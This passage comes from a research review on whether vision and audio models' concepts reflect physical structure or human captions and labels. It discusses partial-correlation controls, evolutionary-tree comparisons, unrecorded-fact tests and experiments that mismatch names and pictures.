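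The main weakness is that researchers decide how strong each influence is. The world's weight would presumably fall if deep objects broke only 70% of the time, and the weight of human choices might rise if photographers kept a tenth of the other scenes instead of half. Researchers could therefore infer little about photographs of real cups from a weight of 0.3 in the simulator. Repeating the experiment at several strengths would at least show how consistent a physical pattern has to be to outweigh a recording habit. Separating the effects of the recording policy and the captions would take eight datasets instead of four, and each would need several networks with different random starting values.

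### The closest existing experiment

Cai and colleagues have already varied both the pictures and the captions in a simpler experiment. They simulated pictures with ten properties, either independent or related to one another, and wrote captions that described anything from one property to all ten. They then trained a predictor to recover each property from the list of numbers the image network produced for each picture.

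When the properties were independent, the predictor recovered those in the captions almost perfectly (R² near 1) and the others hardly at all (R² near 0). When the properties were related, it could partly recover some that were not in the captions. Likewise, in computer-generated images where an object's colour depended on its position, the colour became partly predictable once the captions included the position.

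The world's structure therefore affected what the network represented, but only through the properties that captions described. This favours the data explanation, though the training method made that result likely. The image network only had to match pictures with captions, so its training did not require it to represent anything else. A network that also had to predict the next frame of a video would need to represent whatever determines whether an object breaks, even if no caption mentioned it. Cai and colleagues also tested which properties a predictor could recover, not which objects the network represented as similar.

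Park's city experiment separated the world from the training data too, but kept the world fixed.

### Controlling for human descriptions

Researchers can't change the physics of real cups, but they can measure real objects. They would need three tables of similarities for the same objects: M for the model's similarities, W for similarities measured by instruments, such as genetic distance between animals or differences in material between containers, and H for similarities between people's descriptions of the objects.

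Partial correlation estimates how closely M and W are related after controlling for H. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) uses it to separate what an image model and a language model each contribute to predictions of brain activity. The steps for M, W and H are as follows.

1. Predict M from H with a straight line, and keep the errors.
2. Predict W from H in the same way, and keep those errors.
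3. Correlate the two sets of errors.

A positive result means that when two objects are physically more alike than their descriptions suggest, the model also tends to represent them as more alike than their descriptions suggest. The same number comes from the three ordinary correlations:

r(M, W given H) = [r(M, W) − r(M, H) × r(W, H)] / √[(1 − r(M, H)²) × (1 − r(W, H)²)].

Suppose M and W correlate at 0.6, M and H at 0.8, and W and H at 0.7. The partial correlation between M and W given H is then (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √(0.36 × 0.51) = 0.04 / 0.43 ≈ 0.09, while the partial correlation between M and H given W is 0.67. In this case, the model seems to follow people's descriptions and to resemble the world only because the descriptions do.

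That conclusion doesn't follow, because different causes can produce the same three correlations. In one case, the world influences what people write and the model learns from what they write, which makes the descriptions what statisticians call a mediator. A standard regression then attributes about 0.52 of the 0.6 to the route through descriptions and 0.08 to other routes. Controlling for the descriptions removes the 0.52, although it is a real influence of the world. If the animals had been different, people would have described them differently, and the model would have changed.

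In another case, the model learns from pictures and never receives any descriptions. The animals' appearance determines both the pictures and what people write. If appearance correlates at 0.83 with M, 0.97 with H and 0.72 with W, and nothing else connects these three measures, the three original correlations come out the same. Because people describe what they see, controlling for the descriptions removes most of the effect of appearance, and the partial correlation is again 0.09.

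Training matched networks on the same pictures with and without captions would separate the two explanations. If the correlation between M and W stayed at 0.6 without captions, the model could match the measurements without people's words, though people would still have chosen the pictures. Studying objects whose descriptions match the measurements poorly would also help, since a high correlation between W and H leaves little difference between them to analyse.

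H can also reflect other influences. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that people's odd-one-out choices between words partly followed how concrete the words were, with a partial correlation of 0.53 after controlling for frequency, length and spelling. For four of five language models, the partial correlation was between 0.17 and 0.30. People and models may therefore agree partly because both separate concrete words from abstract ones, and that part of their agreement reveals little about how either groups cups and bowls.

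### Evolutionary trees as an outside measurement

Evolutionary relationships between species are a good source for W because biologists can estimate them without asking how similar the animals seem. Rincón Yepes (2026), in *Phylogenetic signal in marine mammal and bird vocalizations*, compared audio models' representations of 32 species of whales, dolphins and seals with how long ago each pair of species separated. Pairs that share a species aren't independent, so he compared each correlation with those he got from shuffling the species thousands of times.

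For CLAP, a model that learned from sound recordings paired with text, the correlation was 0.41 across all species and 0.82 among whales and dolphins alone. For a set of standard hand-designed sound measurements, the correlations were only 0.04 and 0.45. Similarities in pitch between related animals seem to explain little of CLAP's overall correlation, which fell only from 0.410 to 0.404 after controlling for pitch.

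These models clearly represent something about the animals that reflects their evolutionary history. But Rincón Yepes had no table of human descriptions, so he couldn't test whether words had contributed. Recording also has selection effects. Clips of related species often came from the same expeditions, and the sampling rate of the recordings correlated with evolutionary distance at 0.36. He argues that this effect is far too small to explain a correlation of 0.82.

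The results also show that W depends on which measurement researchers choose. Leopard seals and Weddell seals separated only about 10 million years ago but sound very different, and CLAP represented them as far apart. A model that represents sound accurately won't match the evolutionary tree in such cases, so a low correlation with one measurement doesn't show that the model fails to reflect the world.

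A study of beetles shows how written descriptions can give a model information about the world's structure. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Morphology-Aware Multimodal Representation Learning for Insect Phylogenetic Reconstruction*, used image representations to reconstruct the evolutionary tree of 44 genera. Trees built from DINOv2's representations typically shared 8 of a possible 41 internal branches with the reference tree. Further training on beetle pictures sorted by genus raised this to 9, and adding written descriptions of features such as legs and antennae raised it to 11. GPT-5.2 drafted the descriptions, and trained staff and specialists corrected them.

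The descriptions added only two or three correct branches, and the trees were still mostly wrong. But the descriptions did bring the model closer to the beetles' evolutionary history, so controlling for them would remove some of the structure that the world explanation is about.

### Facts that nobody had recorded

Researchers could also test whether a model's concepts predict facts that nobody had recorded when it was trained. For example, they could take an existing model, buy 500 cups and measure how long each keeps coffee warm. They would fit a predictor to the model's representations of half the cups and test it on the rest. They would then compare this predictor with one that uses only the kinds of description people had written before the model's training. If the first predictor did better, the model's concept of a cup would contain physical information beyond those descriptions.

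Success at predicting unrecorded facts would be hard to interpret. A model could infer an unrecorded fact from recorded ones, such as that thick cups keep drinks warm. Scientists often choose what to measure next with existing categories in mind. It is also hard to prove that a fact appears nowhere in billions of pages and pictures. Failure would be just as ambiguous, because a photograph may not show how thick a cup's walls are.

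Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) ran a weaker version of this test in *BioCLIP 2*, using facts that people had recorded but not used as labels. They trained a model on 214 million images of living things, each labelled with the organism's names and biological classification. Although no label gave beak size or habitat, the model arranged Darwin's finches by beak size. It also separated freshwater fish from other fish more clearly as the training set grew.

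A predictor trained on the model's representations scored 39.8% on a test of fish habitats, compared with 27.9% for the CLIP model that training started from. DINOv2 scored 37.4%, so most of this information seems to be available without labels or captions.

Gu and colleagues attribute the arrangement by habitat and beak size to the labels, because related species tend to live in similar habitats and look alike. In a smaller version of the experiment, removing the broader groups from the labels and keeping only the scientific names lowered the habitat score by 1.3 points. If they are right, this is another case of the mediation problem. The labels use a human classification that biologists designed to follow nature, so the model could have learned something true about fish because people had sorted them well.

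### Where words and physical boundaries disagree

Researchers could also test objects whose physical behaviour and name change at different points. Suppose a series of vessels widens from 6 to 15 centimetres in one-centimetre steps. Vessels narrower than 8 centimetres topple on a sloping tray, while captions switch from "cup" to "bowl" at 12. If the model's representation changes most at 8 centimetres, it reflects the physical boundary, and if it changes most at 12, it reflects the captions.

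This test is based on research on categorical perception, in which people more easily tell two things apart when a category boundary lies between them. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) describes two accounts of the effect, in which the distances around a boundary are stretched either by learning the categories or by a break in the input, without any knowledge of the categories. The paper reports such stretching in language models where numbers gain a digit, as between 99 and 100. That break comes from how people write numbers, because the quantities themselves increase evenly.

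A jump in the model's distances needs careful checking, because equal steps in width may not produce equal changes in the picture. A model that has never seen a vessel topple also can't be expected to represent the width at which toppling begins. Many human-made objects have no sharp physical boundary to test.

Differences between languages would help locate the verbal boundaries. Kučerová and List (2025), in *Everybody Likes to Sleep*, linked 17 sets of object names covering 30 languages. Researchers could use these to find objects that languages group differently, then train the same network on the same pictures with captions in two languages and see whether the jump moves. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models used more than 20 common colour terms in English and Chinese but fewer than ten in most other languages, and suggests that uneven training data caused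 this. But a model may name a colour differently in two languages without representing it differently.

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) report the closest existing test of a conflict between words and pictures in their paper, *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*. They connected DINOv2 to a language model and trained only the small network between them, using yes-or-no questions about specific things in THINGS photographs, such as whether a picture showed a koala. They left broader words such as "animal" out of the training questions, then tested whether the combined model could apply these broader words to new pictures.

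In other versions, they mismatched names and pictures. "Crow" might be paired with pictures of another kind of bird, such as penguins, or of something unrelated, such as kayaks. The table gives the results for the largest language model they used. The score balances performance on "yes" and "no" answers, and random guessing would give about 50.

| How names and pictures were matched | Score |
|---|---|
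| Correctly | 78.4 |
| Mixed up within a broad category | 79.8 |
| Mixed up across categories | 50.0 |
| Baseline: always the more common answer | 39.2 |

The language model had learned that crows, parrots and cardinals are all birds, and this did not depend on the pictures. But it could apply this knowledge to pictures only when the pictures under those names resembled one another. This counts against the idea that words alone can impose a category on any collection of objects. It also roughly fits a mixture of the two explanations, since the model needed both the word "bird" and similar pictures.

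Xu and colleagues also swapped the names of whole categories, pairing the names of birds with pictures of school supplies. The score was 51.5, against 57.5 with correct names in the same smaller experiment, and the difference was not statistically significant. But 51.5 is hardly better than guessing, so this is weak evidence that any group of similar pictures would work equally well.

None of these tests fully separates the influence of the world from that of human choices. DINOv2 and the language model had formed their concepts before the names changed, so the results concern how existing concepts connect. Xu and colleagues also measured how similar the pictures in a category were using DINOv2, whose developers used human-made collections to select its training images.
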